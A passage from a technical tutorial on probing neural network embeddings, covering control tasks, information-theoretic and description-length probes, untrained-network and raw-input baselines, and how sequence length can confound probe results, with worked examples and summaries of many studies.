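A more familiar check is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels among the individual examples, retrains the probe and repeats this many times. If none of 999 shuffles gives a score as high as the real one, the p-value is 1/1,000, because the real labelling counts as one of the 1,000. The test shows whether the score is higher than chance would produce. It can also expose an error such as choosing the probe's settings on the test set, if each repetition includes that step.

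Shuffling the labels does not measure how well a probe can memorise, because even a probe that memorises very well will score at about chance on held-out examples. After shuffling, one occurrence of "make" may be labelled a noun and the next an adverb, so remembering the first doesn't help with the second. In the *Pride and Prejudice* study, the expected score of a probe trained on shuffled labels is at most about 70%, the share of the largest category. A control task that gives each word one random label could produce a much higher score, because many of the same words occur in training and testing.

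Probe-Ably, a toolkit by Ferreira and colleagues, creates a control task automatically by assigning random labels to the examples, unless the user supplies another one. If each occurrence of a word is a separate example, this is close to a permutation test, so the resulting "selectivity" mostly measures how far the probe is above chance. Ferreira and colleagues used Hewitt and Liang's control task instead for their part-of-speech demonstration.

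If no item occurs twice, as in a set of distinct sentences or proteins, giving each item a random label is the same as labelling every example at random. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences than to properties of words. The researcher has to find something else that recurs across the training and test sets and that a probe could use to predict the label.

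In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used position in a text. They studied chains of thought, the intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer. They copied the embedding of each token in a chain into a second run of the model, which had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the embedding "recovering" if the second run answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. A linear probe predicted these labels on questions it had not seen in training.

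Embeddings from early in the chain succeed more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well just by working out where in the chain an embedding came from. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to check this:

- **Origin control.** All embeddings at the same position get the same random label, with the overall success rate unchanged. The probe can predict these labels only by recognising the position.
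- **Within-position control.** The real labels are shuffled among embeddings at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but there is no longer any link between the label and the individual embedding.

For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 reasoning tasks, where 0.5 is chance. The origin control reached 0.615 and the within-position control 0.552. The within-position control is more useful here because it shows how well a probe can do using the actual relationship between position and success. Position alone clearly cannot account for the real probes' score. But the shuffling also breaks the link between labels and questions, so a probe that detected easy questions, on which many embeddings succeed, would beat this control too. Separating that explanation from the intended one would require another control that shuffles labels among the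 embeddings of a single question.

### The strongest probe or the simplest?

Hewitt and Liang prefer probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite: researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex it is. Their reasoning starts from the view that probing estimates the mutual information between the embedding R and the label T,

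I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the embedding, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. We can't compute H(T | R) directly, but apart from sampling error, it is never higher than a probe's cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂(probability given to the correct label) on new examples. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information between label and embedding, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits and a probe's cross-entropy on BERT embeddings was 0.23 bits, so the embeddings carry at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech.

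On this view, there is no point asking whether the embedding encodes the category or the probe has learned the task, since a probe can only predict new labels from information in its input. Pimentel and colleagues also question penalising a probe for memorising, since learning a language involves memorising many words. They also object that control tasks are unlike language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task.

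They accept that, by their argument, a perfect probe would measure how predictable the tags are from English text and reveal nothing about BERT. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different embeddings, so in principle one could recover a sentence from its embeddings. The embeddings then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

Instead of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which remove information from the embedding and leave the labels unchanged. Their main one replaces each BERT vector with a fastText vector, which is the same for a word in every context. The gain is the labels' mutual information with BERT minus their mutual information with fastText. For English tags it was 0.16 bits, because the cross-entropy was 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. The gain was positive in only five of eleven languages.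 In Turkish it was −0.13 bits, although the true gain can't be negative, because the BERT vector also identifies the word and so contains at least as much information as the fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the difficulty of training the probes on limited data. Even the strongest probes they could train therefore missed information that was there, and the measured gain partly reflected how easy the information was to learn from each kind of embedding. They concede that many users of simple probes care about ease of extraction, and that they don't define it.

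Much of the disagreement goes away once the claim is specific. A strong probe is better for showing that information is present, but showing that a category is linearly decodable requires a linear probe. A nonlinear probe can combine features that the model represents separately into a category that the model never computes. Hewitt and Liang suspected that their nonlinear probes did this when they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, by combining signs of a plural with signs of a name. Their linear probes made this mistake less often. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the nonlinear probe made fewer mistakes overall. Memorising remains a concern for both claims, because even the linear probe learned most of the random tags.

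Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two sides. They rewrite a probe's cross-entropy as

H(T) − I(T; R) + KL,

where KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities. A low cross-entropy can thus come from an informative embedding or from a probe that fits well, so Hewitt and Liang's distinction is meaningful. They then show that if one measures both kinds of control by cross-entropy and the randomisation is ideal, both estimate I(T; R), with errors that differ only by terms unrelated to the embeddings.

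The proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the embeddings. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, because the embedding identifies the word and the word determines the label, as Li and colleagues' experiment illustrates. The experimental support is also weak. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same control, but those correlations were only 0.06 to 0.18. The two controls may therefore pick different probes.

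### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a definition of ease of extraction, which Pimentel and colleagues left undefined. Suppose Alice has embeddings and their labels, while Bob has only the embeddings. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the embeddings, a probe can predict most of them and the message can be short. The description length is the length of this message, including the bits needed to convey the probe as well as the labels.

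The easier of their two methods is the online code:

1. Divide the labelled examples into successive blocks. Voita and Titov's blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, up to 100% of the data.
2. Send the first block without any prediction, at log₂K bits per label for K categories.
3. Train a probe on everything sent so far. Bob can train an identical one, so Alice never has to send its weights.
4. Use the probe to send the next block. Each label costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label.
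5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all the labels are sent, and add up the bits.

For example, suppose 800 examples from two equally likely categories are divided into blocks ending at examples 100, 200, 400 and 800. The first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode. If the probe gives the correct labels a probability of 0.9 after training on those 100 examples, each remaining label takes about 0.15 bits and the total is about 206 bits. If a probe on another embedding gives them a probability of 0.5 until it has trained on 400 examples, and 0.9 after that, the total is about 461 bits. The second total is higher because the probe needed more data to reach the same performance.

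Their other method, the variational code, charges directly for the information in the probe's weights and removes units that the probe does not need. Both methods gave similar results. Voita and Titov applied them to ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
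|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First context-dependent layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second context-dependent layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the fixed word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needed a much longer code for the random tags. It could memorise them, but only after seeing a large share of the data. With the variational code, the probe also ended up larger for the random tags. On the first context-dependent layer, its two hidden layers shrank to 272 and 260 units for the random tags, compared with 55 and 35 for the real ones.

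Description length was also more stable than accuracy. On the fixed word vectors, the real task ranked ahead of the random one in only 2 of 10 probe designs by accuracy, but in all 10 by description length. The order of the two upper layers by accuracy changed with the probe's random starting weights, but their order by description length did not. Researchers still use description-length probes, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). However, description length still depends on the kind of probe, how it is trained and how much data there is.

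Code length and selectivity rank ELMo's two context-dependent layers in opposite orders, so it remains unsettled which layer represents part of speech better. The code for the real tags is shorter on the first layer (96 kilobits against 115), but selectivity is higher on the second. The orders differ because selectivity also takes the control task into account. Dividing the code length for the random tags by that for the real ones gives 5.4 for the first layer and 6.2 for the second, which again favours the second. Part of speech is easier to learn from the first layer, but its advantage over arbitrary facts about words is larger on the second.

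## Would an untrained network or the raw input score as well?

Even a probe that memorises nothing can score well for reasons unrelated to the model's training. The category may be easy to predict from the raw input or from the embeddings of a network with random weights. A high score is evidence that the model learned to represent the category only if it is higher than the scores of probes trained on these two baselines.

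### An embedding adds no information to its input

Let X be the input, C its category and E = f(X) its embedding. The data processing inequality states that

I(C; E) ≤ I(C; X).

The proof is short. There are two ways to split the information that X and E together carry about C:

I(C; X) + I(C; E | X) = I(C; E) + I(C; X | E).

The input determines the embedding, so once X is known, E adds no information about C and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right is never negative, so I(C; E) cannot exceed I(C; X).

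An embedding can't contain more information about an input's category than the input itself does, even if the model has learned a great deal about the world. This is because mutual information measures what could be inferred by an ideal observer who already knows which inputs belong to which category. The name "Lima" tells that observer the city's continent, although nobody could work it out from the spelling. If a trained model gives Lima and Quito similar embeddings, a probe trained on Quito but not Lima can classify Lima correctly. Training the model has made the information accessible to a probe that learns from few examples.

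*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a measure of information for a learner with a limited set of examples. The data processing inequality does not hold for this measure, so an embedding can be more informative than its input. A probe's score can likewise be higher on an embedding than on its input, so it makes sense to compare the score on the embedding with the score on a simpler baseline.

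### Simple features of the input

For text, the simplest baseline is a classifier trained on word counts, often with less weight on words that occur in many documents (TF-IDF). In one of its tests, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires the probe to beat such a classifier by at least 10 percentage points.

For proteins, the counterpart is the share of each of the 20 amino acids in the sequence (its composition), or of each of the 400 possible pairs of neighbours. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) compares probes that separate viral from cellular proteins with classifiers trained on composition, neighbouring pairs or length. The best of these simple classifiers had an AUROC of 0.883, while probes on ESM, a family of protein language models, reached 0.967–0.997. The language models make the category easier to predict, but the best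 simple classifier already covers more than three quarters of the distance from chance (0.5) to the best probe.

Sometimes pretrained embeddings don't beat simple features. *Exploring the limits of pre-trained embeddings in machine-guided protein design* (2026) tested several representations for predicting whether variants of a virus used in gene therapy are viable. A plain record of which amino acid is at each position, compressed with a method closely related to PCA, gave better overall results than the embeddings of ESM2 or ProtBERT, and the best of any representation tested.

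Another baseline for a language model is the token embedding. This is the vector that enters the first layer, and it is the same for a token in every context. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained probes at every layer of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, to tell positive from negative adjectives in fixed sentence templates. None of the adjectives in the 48 test prompts appeared in the 144 training prompts. The probe on the token embeddings was 100% accurate, and accuracy stayed at or near 100% through all 26 layers. The high scores at later layers therefore don't show that those layers compute sentiment.

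Leung then added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. A linear probe on averaged token embeddings cannot solve this task, because it would have to score "wonderful" above "terrible" in sentences without "not" and below it in sentences with "not". Adding the same vector for "not" to both sentences leaves their order unchanged. Accuracy was 50% on the token embeddings, 73% at layer 4 and 100% at layer 8. The early layers therefore combine the adjective with the negation in a form that a linear probe can use.

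Neither curve shows what training contributed. Token embeddings are themselves learned, and "glorious" is close to "wonderful" because of training. With random token embeddings, a probe would have little basis for classifying adjectives it had never seen. The first result shows that the layers above the token embeddings were not needed, but training probably was. Negation did require those layers, but they may not have needed training, because layers with random weights can also combine two words. Comparing Gemma with an untrained copy would settle both points.

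### Untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture, number of dimensions and pooling as the model, but random weights. It is a more demanding baseline than random vectors, such as those in the *Pride and Prejudice* study, because it passes on much of its input. Random vectors contain no information about the input, so beating them shows only that the model's embeddings contain some. *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation* (2025) uses both baselines for proteins. Even an untrained transformer gives similar sequences similar embeddings, so its score shows roughly how well a probe can do from sequence similarity alone.

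Random weights can even make a category easier to decode than it is from the raw input. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. The probes' error fell from 8% on the pixels to 2% on the network's layers. Most of the improvement came at the first step that sets negative numbers to zero.

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared trained and untrained LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a summary of it forward. Their probes predicted parts of speech and supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, so the results do not show how well a linear classifier would do. The table compares the first layer of their best type of model, trained on 63 million sentences,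 with the same layer of an untrained network. The baseline gives each word its most common label in the probe's training set.

| Task | Labelled data used | Most common label | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.0% |
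| Supertags | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 83.9% |

With all the labels, the untrained network scores only 3 points below the trained model on parts of speech and 8 below it on supertags. With 1% of the labels, it falls below the simple baseline, while the trained model loses little on parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough labels, the probe on the untrained network memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. In support of this, they found that probes identified a word's neighbours better from untrained networks than from any trained one. Training had discarded some detail about individual words and made grammatical categories easier to learn, an advantage that mostly doesn't show when the probe has all the labels.

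Reducing the number of labels doesn't always reveal an advantage for pretraining. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares pretrained models of electrical brain activity with untrained copies. On four added tasks, including sleep staging and emotion recognition, the untrained copy did at least as well in 9 of 23 comparisons. With only 10% of the labels, the gap shifted in favor of pretraining by more than 0.02 in only 5 of 18 cases, and in three of those five the pretrained model still did no better than the untrained one.

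A single untrained network is also an unreliable baseline. In the EEG study, two random draws of the same network differed in score by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends drawing many untrained networks and calculating a p-value as in a permutation test, with the networks in place of shuffled labels. With 100 untrained networks, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01.

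The researchers applied this test to BERT. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 untrained copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the untrained copies. The results for the layers that did not are hard to interpret, because the samples were small (1,000 sentences for sentiment and 500 for parts of speech) and the trained model's advantage on sentiment was growing in the later layers. The category may well be linearly decodable from those layers, but the experiment has not shown that training made it so.

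Which weights are randomised also matters. In another experiment, the same researchers used the language model Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers above. The token embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The output of the random layers gave 0.38, and the output of the trained layers scored higher than that. This baseline isolates the contribution of the layers, because a fully random network would also have removed the geographic information in the token embeddings.

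### Why random features work

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain why an untrained network can do so well in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They mostly consider continuous targets, such as an object's position in a picture, and measure a linear probe's success by R² on new examples, which they call forward R².

Their argument starts from a standard result about random features. Suppose each coordinate of the embedding is a function ψ_ω(x) with its own random weights ω. One can write many targets z(x) as an average over all the features that the network could have drawn:

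z(x) = E_ω[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)],

where β(ω) is the weight that the target needs on that feature. A network with d coordinates contains d random samples of these features. If a probe gives the i-th one the weight β(ωᵢ)/d, its prediction is a sample mean whose expected value is z(x). As with any sample mean, the error shrinks as the sample grows. The expected squared error is at most

K²B² / d,

where K is the largest size of any feature and B² limits the average of β². With K = 1 and B = 5, for example, 1,000 coordinates bring the expected squared error down to 0.025 or less. Smooth targets generally have a small B, while targets that change abruptly with the input need a larger one and therefore a wider network. The result guarantees only that good probe weights exist. A probe may need many labelled examples to find them.

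To test this at realistic widths, Kutluozen and colleagues drew random points in a square and converted each into 256 numbers with fixed random cosine functions. They fed these numbers into a two-layer network and used a linear probe to predict the point's two coordinates from the network's output. With random weights, forward R² rose steadily with width and was close to 1 by a width of about 100. Networks trained on exactly this task could hardly score higher, so forward R² no longer distinguished trained networks from untrained ones.

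### Three further tests

The embeddings nevertheless had very different shapes. In the trained network, they lay almost on a plane that reproduced the square. In the untrained one, they lay on a curved surface, and most of their variance had no linear relation to the coordinates. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests that can detect this difference.

**Reverse predictivity** predicts the embedding from the target instead of the target from the embedding. If f(x) is the embedding and W and μ are the best-fitting weights and constants, then

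R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖².

Reverse R² is the share of the embeddings' variance that the target explains. Lampinen and colleagues used it to compare easy and hard features. Suppose one coordinate of an embedding equals z and 99 others have the same variance but are unrelated to z. A probe can recover z perfectly, so forward R² is 1, but reverse R² is 0.01. With k target variables, reverse R² cannot exceed the share of variance that the first k principal components explain.

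**Spectral concentration** measures whether the target lies in the leading components. The researcher keeps as many components as there are independent target variables, rescales each to a variance of 1 and calculates reverse R² on them. A high value means the leading components are mostly linear functions of the target, however much variance each one had before rescaling.

**Transfer** tests a probe under conditions that differ from those of its training, for instance on pictures in another visual style.

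In the simulation at a width of 1,024, forward R² was 1.000 for both trained and untrained networks, but reverse R² was 0.99 for a trained network and about 0.2 for an untrained one. The trained network reached 0.99 only with weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Without it, reverse R² fell to 0.78, although the network was just as accurate. The other two tests worked less well on wide networks. At that width, spectral concentration was 0.71 even in untrained networks, and their transfer to points outside the training region was nearly as good as that of trained networks.

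### DINOv3 and its untrained version

Kutluozen and colleagues then applied the tests to DINOv3, an image model that learns from unlabelled pictures. The version they mainly used has 768-dimensional embeddings. They generated 10,000 scenes, each with four people and two animals, and drew every scene in two styles, underwater and Wild West. The targets were the 12 numbers for the positions of the people and animals.

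Forward R² was 0.88 for DINOv3 and 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. Much of this gap came from the probe's regularisation. The untrained embeddings have 14 to 29 times less variance, so their probe needs larger weights, and a fixed penalty on large weights lowers its score more. Tuning the penalty separately for each network raised the untrained score to 0.66 and DINOv3's to 0.91. A fair comparison with an untrained baseline therefore requires tuning its probe too.

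Reverse R² was 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for the untrained version, and spectral concentration was 0.26 and 0.03. To test transfer, the researchers trained probes on one style and tested them on the other, this time using embeddings averaged over the picture. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained version. Training gave the positions a larger share of the variance and made the probe's directions more stable across styles. Even after training, the positions explained only about a third of the variance that 12 variables could have explained.

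The comparison with raw pixels is less favorable to DINOv3. The table gives results for these scenes and for three standard collections of simple pictures, with tuned penalties for both versions of DINOv3. The pixel baseline uses each picture at 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 3,072 numbers.

| Pictures | Forward R²: DINOv3 | Untrained | Pixels | Reverse R²: DINOv3 | Untrained | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
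| Two-style scenes | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.998 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

On the two-style scenes, a linear probe finds the positions more accurately from the pixels of small pictures than from DINOv3's embeddings, and reverse R² is about the same for both. DINOv3 looks good compared with its untrained version partly because the random layers made the positions harder to read than they were in the pixels. An untrained network can be too easy a baseline, so the raw input is worth reporting as well.

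On the other three collections, reverse R² is higher for the untrained version than for DINOv3, even where DINOv3 has the higher forward R². These pictures show a single object in a simple setting, so properties such as its position, size and colour account for much of the variation in the pixels. They also account for much of the variation in the embeddings of a random network that stays close to its input. Dividing by the ceiling puts DINOv3 ahead on MPI3D (0.53 against 0.42) but not on the other two. Coding the properties as numbers in a different way also reversed the result for two of the six combinations of model and collection. Reverse R² is therefore a poor score for ranking models, because a high value does not show that the network learned the chosen properties. A low value does show that those properties do not dominate the variance.

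Forward and reverse R² can move in opposite directions among trained models. Across three DINOv3 models, forward R² on the two-style scenes rose from 0.86 for the smallest to 0.91 for the largest, while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

### From positions to categories

Most of these targets are continuous, but the argument about random features also applies to categories. A smooth function cannot match category labels exactly, because they change abruptly at the boundary, but a classifier needs only a score with the correct sign, which a smooth function can provide for examples that aren't close to the boundary. High accuracy from a wide untrained network should therefore be no more surprising than a high forward R².

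For categories, reverse R² is the share of the embeddings' total variance that lies between the category means. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where the class means were at −3 and 3, this is 9 out of 110, or 8%, although a linear classifier was 99.9% accurate. A two-way category has only one independent variable, so the highest possible reverse R² is the first component's share of the variance, which was 91%. Spectral concentration would be zero because the first component was unrelated to the classes.

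Kutluozen and colleagues also tested real categories, using 20,000 photographs from CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels. Forward R² was 0.39 for DINOv3 and 0.07 for its untrained version, while reverse R² was 0.17 and 0.07. The forward gap may be too large, because these probes used the same fixed penalty that had lowered the untrained network's scores on the drawn scenes. The variance explained by the labels was 28% of its ceiling in DINOv3 and 7% in the untrained version. Training made these categories more prominent in the embeddings, but most of the variance in the leading components still had no linear relation to the 40 labels.

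## How does sequence length affect the plot and the probe?

Categories often differ in length. For example, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) compares prompts from AI benchmarks with the opening messages of ordinary chats. At first, the median benchmark prompt had 248 characters and the median chat message had 113. Embeddings have the same number of dimensions whatever the input length, but pooled embeddings still contain information about that length. A probe or a PCA plot can therefore separate two categories by length, even if the model represents no other difference between them.

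### How averaging carries length

Suppose that the L token vectors t₁, …, t_L of a sequence are independent and come from the same distribution. Let m be its mean and v its total variance, which is the expected squared distance of a token vector from m. Mean pooling gives the embedding e = (1/L) Σᵢ tᵢ, so

‖e − m‖² = (1/L²) ‖Σᵢ (tᵢ − m)‖².

Expanding the right-hand side gives L squared terms, each with an expected value of v. It also gives products of different tokens' deviations, which have an expected value of zero because the tokens are independent. The expected squared distance from m is therefore v/L, and

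E‖e‖² = ‖m‖² + v/L.

Longer sequences tend to have embeddings that are closer to m and have smaller norms (distances from the origin). The table shows approximate values for ‖m‖² = 1 and v = 100. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones.

| Tokens averaged | Squared norm | Cosine similarity of two embeddings | Component along m after rescaling to norm 1 |
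|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.89 |

In a PCA plot of plain averages, a category of short sequences has the same centre as one of long sequences but spreads more widely. Making sequences four times as long halves the width of their cloud.

In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) note that applications commonly rescale text embeddings to a norm of 1. Rescaling moves the centres apart because long sequences then have a larger component along m, as the last column shows. Suppose half the sequences have 100 tokens and half have 400, with v spread evenly over 768 dimensions. After rescaling, the direction of m has about 19 times as much variance as any other, so it becomes the first principal component. The plot would show two separate clusters, even though every token came from the same distribution.

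### When a linear probe can read the length

When embeddings are plain averages, a linear probe's score w·e + b has the expected value w·m + b at every length. Two categories that differ only in length then have the same mean embedding, and with unlimited data logistic regression would give every dimension a weight of zero. A probe with a hidden layer can still recover the length, because it can approximate the embedding's norm, which varies with length.

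If the researcher sums the token vectors instead of averaging them, the expected embedding is Lm, where L is the sequence length and m is the expected token vector. The component along m grows in proportion to the length, so a linear probe can recover the length directly. Averages rescaled to norm 1 show the same effect more weakly. Both cases require m to be nonzero.

Token vectors can also depend on their position, so even a plain average can carry information about sequence length. Delisle and Tan found that some models have enormous values at the first token. If a coordinate is 1,000 there and near zero everywhere else, its average is about 10 over 100 tokens and 2.5 over 400. Code that mistakenly includes padding in the average, the filler tokens that make all sequences in a batch the same length, has a similar effect.

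The strength of these effects depends on the model. Hara and colleagues found that text encoders trained to place similar texts close together also tend to concentrate the token vectors within each text. This concentration makes v smaller, which should weaken the trace of length in the embeddings.

### Length in averaged word vectors

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested whether sentence embeddings encode sentence length. They sorted 200,000 Wikipedia sentences into eight bins by length, from 5–8 words to 34–70, and trained a classifier to predict the bin from the embedding. Always guessing the most common bin would be 20.1% accurate. With embeddings from an LSTM trained to reproduce the sentence, accuracy was 82–87% when the embeddings had enough dimensions. With averaged word2vec vectors, it was 45–65%,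 depending on the number of dimensions. This surprised the researchers because an average doesn't record how many vectors went into it.

One possible explanation was that some words are typical of long sentences. To test this, Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary, and accuracy fell only slightly. They also found that the norm of the average fell as sentences grew longer, most steeply among short sentences. The v/L term predicts this pattern, because it falls by v/10 when a sentence goes from 5 words to 10, but by only v/70 when it goes from 35 to 70.

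The classifier had a hidden layer as wide as the embedding, so it was not a linear probe. The experiment therefore shows that averaged vectors contain information about sentence length, but not that a linear probe could decode it. When sentences are made of random words, the tokens of every sentence come from the same distribution, so a linear probe should have done little better than the baseline.

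### Long texts and long answers

*Pooling and Semantic Shift* by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examines why embeddings of long texts become closer together. They prove that replacing each vector in a set with an average of itself and k others reduces the mean distance between the vectors, and that the reduction grows with k. For n vectors, changes in the dot products reduce the distance by at most 1/n of its original value. Most of the fall in cosine distance comes from the smaller norms, as in the table above.

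Gao and colleagues argue, however, that changes of subject within a text matter more than its length. If C is the mean cosine distance between the k sentences of a text, the mean distance from those sentences to their average is

1 − √(1 − C(k − 1)/k).

For ten sentences, this is 0.05 if C is 0.1 and 0.26 if C is 0.5. If a text keeps to one subject, its average embedding stays close to the embeddings of its sentences, however many there are. The tokens of such a text share its subject, so they are not independent draws from one distribution common to all texts, and averaging doesn't remove what they share. Two categories whose texts are equally long can therefore differ in how tightly their embeddings cluster, if the texts in one change subject more.

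Using the last token's vector avoids averaging, but that vector may also encode length. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three language models with 7–8 billion parameters to predict the answer's length in tokens from the vector of the prompt's last token. On datasets of ordinary questions and problems, the probes' average error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of always guessing the median length.

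For Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, the probe's error in predicting the answer's length was 42 tokens, against 59 for always guessing the median. A regression on the prompt's length and words achieved about half of that improvement, so the wording of the prompt could account for part of the probe's success. This matters for any category that affects the answer's length. A probe for difficult questions, for instance, might succeed by detecting that a long answer is coming, even if difficult and easy questions are equally long.

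### How well length does alone

Suppose two equally large categories have mean lengths of 300 and 400 tokens, and the lengths in each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50. The best cut-off is 350, which is one standard deviation from each mean, so length alone classifies 84% of the sequences correctly. The AUROC is the probability that a random sequence from the long category is longer than a random one from the short category. The difference between their lengths has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50√2, or about 71, so the AUROC is 0.92. A probe with 84% accuracy on these categories would be no evidence that the embeddings encode anything but length.

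Real lengths are not normally distributed, so it is better to train a classifier on the actual lengths, using the same split and metric as the probe. In the large English web corpus that Borbély and Kornai (2019) analysed in *Sentence length*, sentences average 24 words, but the longest has 3,052. The classifier should be able to fit a curved relationship, for example by including log L and 1/L as inputs, because one category may contain both the shortest and the longest sequences.

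Sequence length alone can be a strong baseline. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) used linear probes to predict how many propositions, or minimal units of meaning, people find in a sentence. The probes' predictions correlated with the human counts at 0.77, 0.79 and 0.83 for three embedding models. The number of tokens alone correlated at 0.81, higher than two of the three probes.

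A probe that predicts no better than length alone may still capture other information. When the researchers controlled for length, the probes' correlations remained at 0.40–0.49. The correlation for an established rule-based idea counter fell from 0.66 to −0.18 under the same control, so its apparent success had come from length.

A significance test is a poor substitute for a length-only classifier because it doesn't measure how accurately length predicts the category. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports no significant difference in length among questions at six levels of complexity (p = 0.053), and concludes that length is unlikely to explain the probe's accuracy. But a p-value just above 0.05 doesn't show that the lengths are equal.

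### Matching, stratifying and truncating

Matching selects examples so that the categories have the same distribution of lengths. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* sorted its benchmark prompts and chat messages into 30 bins by length and drew equal numbers of prompts and messages from each bin. This left 1,076 of each.

Matching makes no assumption about how length affects the embeddings, but it can discard a lot of data. In the worked example, the two length distributions overlap by 32%, so matching can keep at most 32% of each category. The kept examples are unusually long for one category and unusually short for the other, so the result may not hold for typical examples. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) also warn in *Confound-leakage* that this kind of selection can raise the test score by removing examples that are hard to classify.

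Stratifying keeps more of the data. The researcher computes the probe's score separately within bands of similar length and averages the results. The bands must be narrow. In the worked example, length alone still predicts the category with 62% accuracy in a band of 325 to 375 tokens, compared with 52% in a band of 345 to 355.

Li and colleagues formed 2,341 pairs of test sentences with exactly the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions. The probes correctly ranked the two sentences by number of propositions in 67–71% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the probes use information beyond length, and a more direct test than controlling for length statistically.

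Their probes had trained on sentences of all lengths. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) recommends a similar approach for brain imaging, in which the confound and the label are independent in the test set and the model trains on the remaining data. A high score on this test set shows that the probe has learned more than the confound. A low score is harder to interpret, because the probe may have learned to rely on length even though the embeddings also encode the category. Training on length-matched data as well would show whether this happened.

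Truncation cuts every sequence to the same length, so every average covers the same number of tokens. In the worked example, cutting to the first 200 tokens would exclude only the 2% of sequences in the shorter category that have fewer than 200. But truncation also removes any evidence of the category in the rest of the sequence. The opening of a long article may differ in style from most of a short one, and part of a protein may not behave like the whole. The researcher must truncate the sequences before running the model, because in a model such as BERT each token's vector depends on the whole text. Averaging only the first 200 vectors from the full text would leave some trace of the rest.

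### Residualising

Residualising keeps all the examples and changes the embeddings instead. It works as follows.

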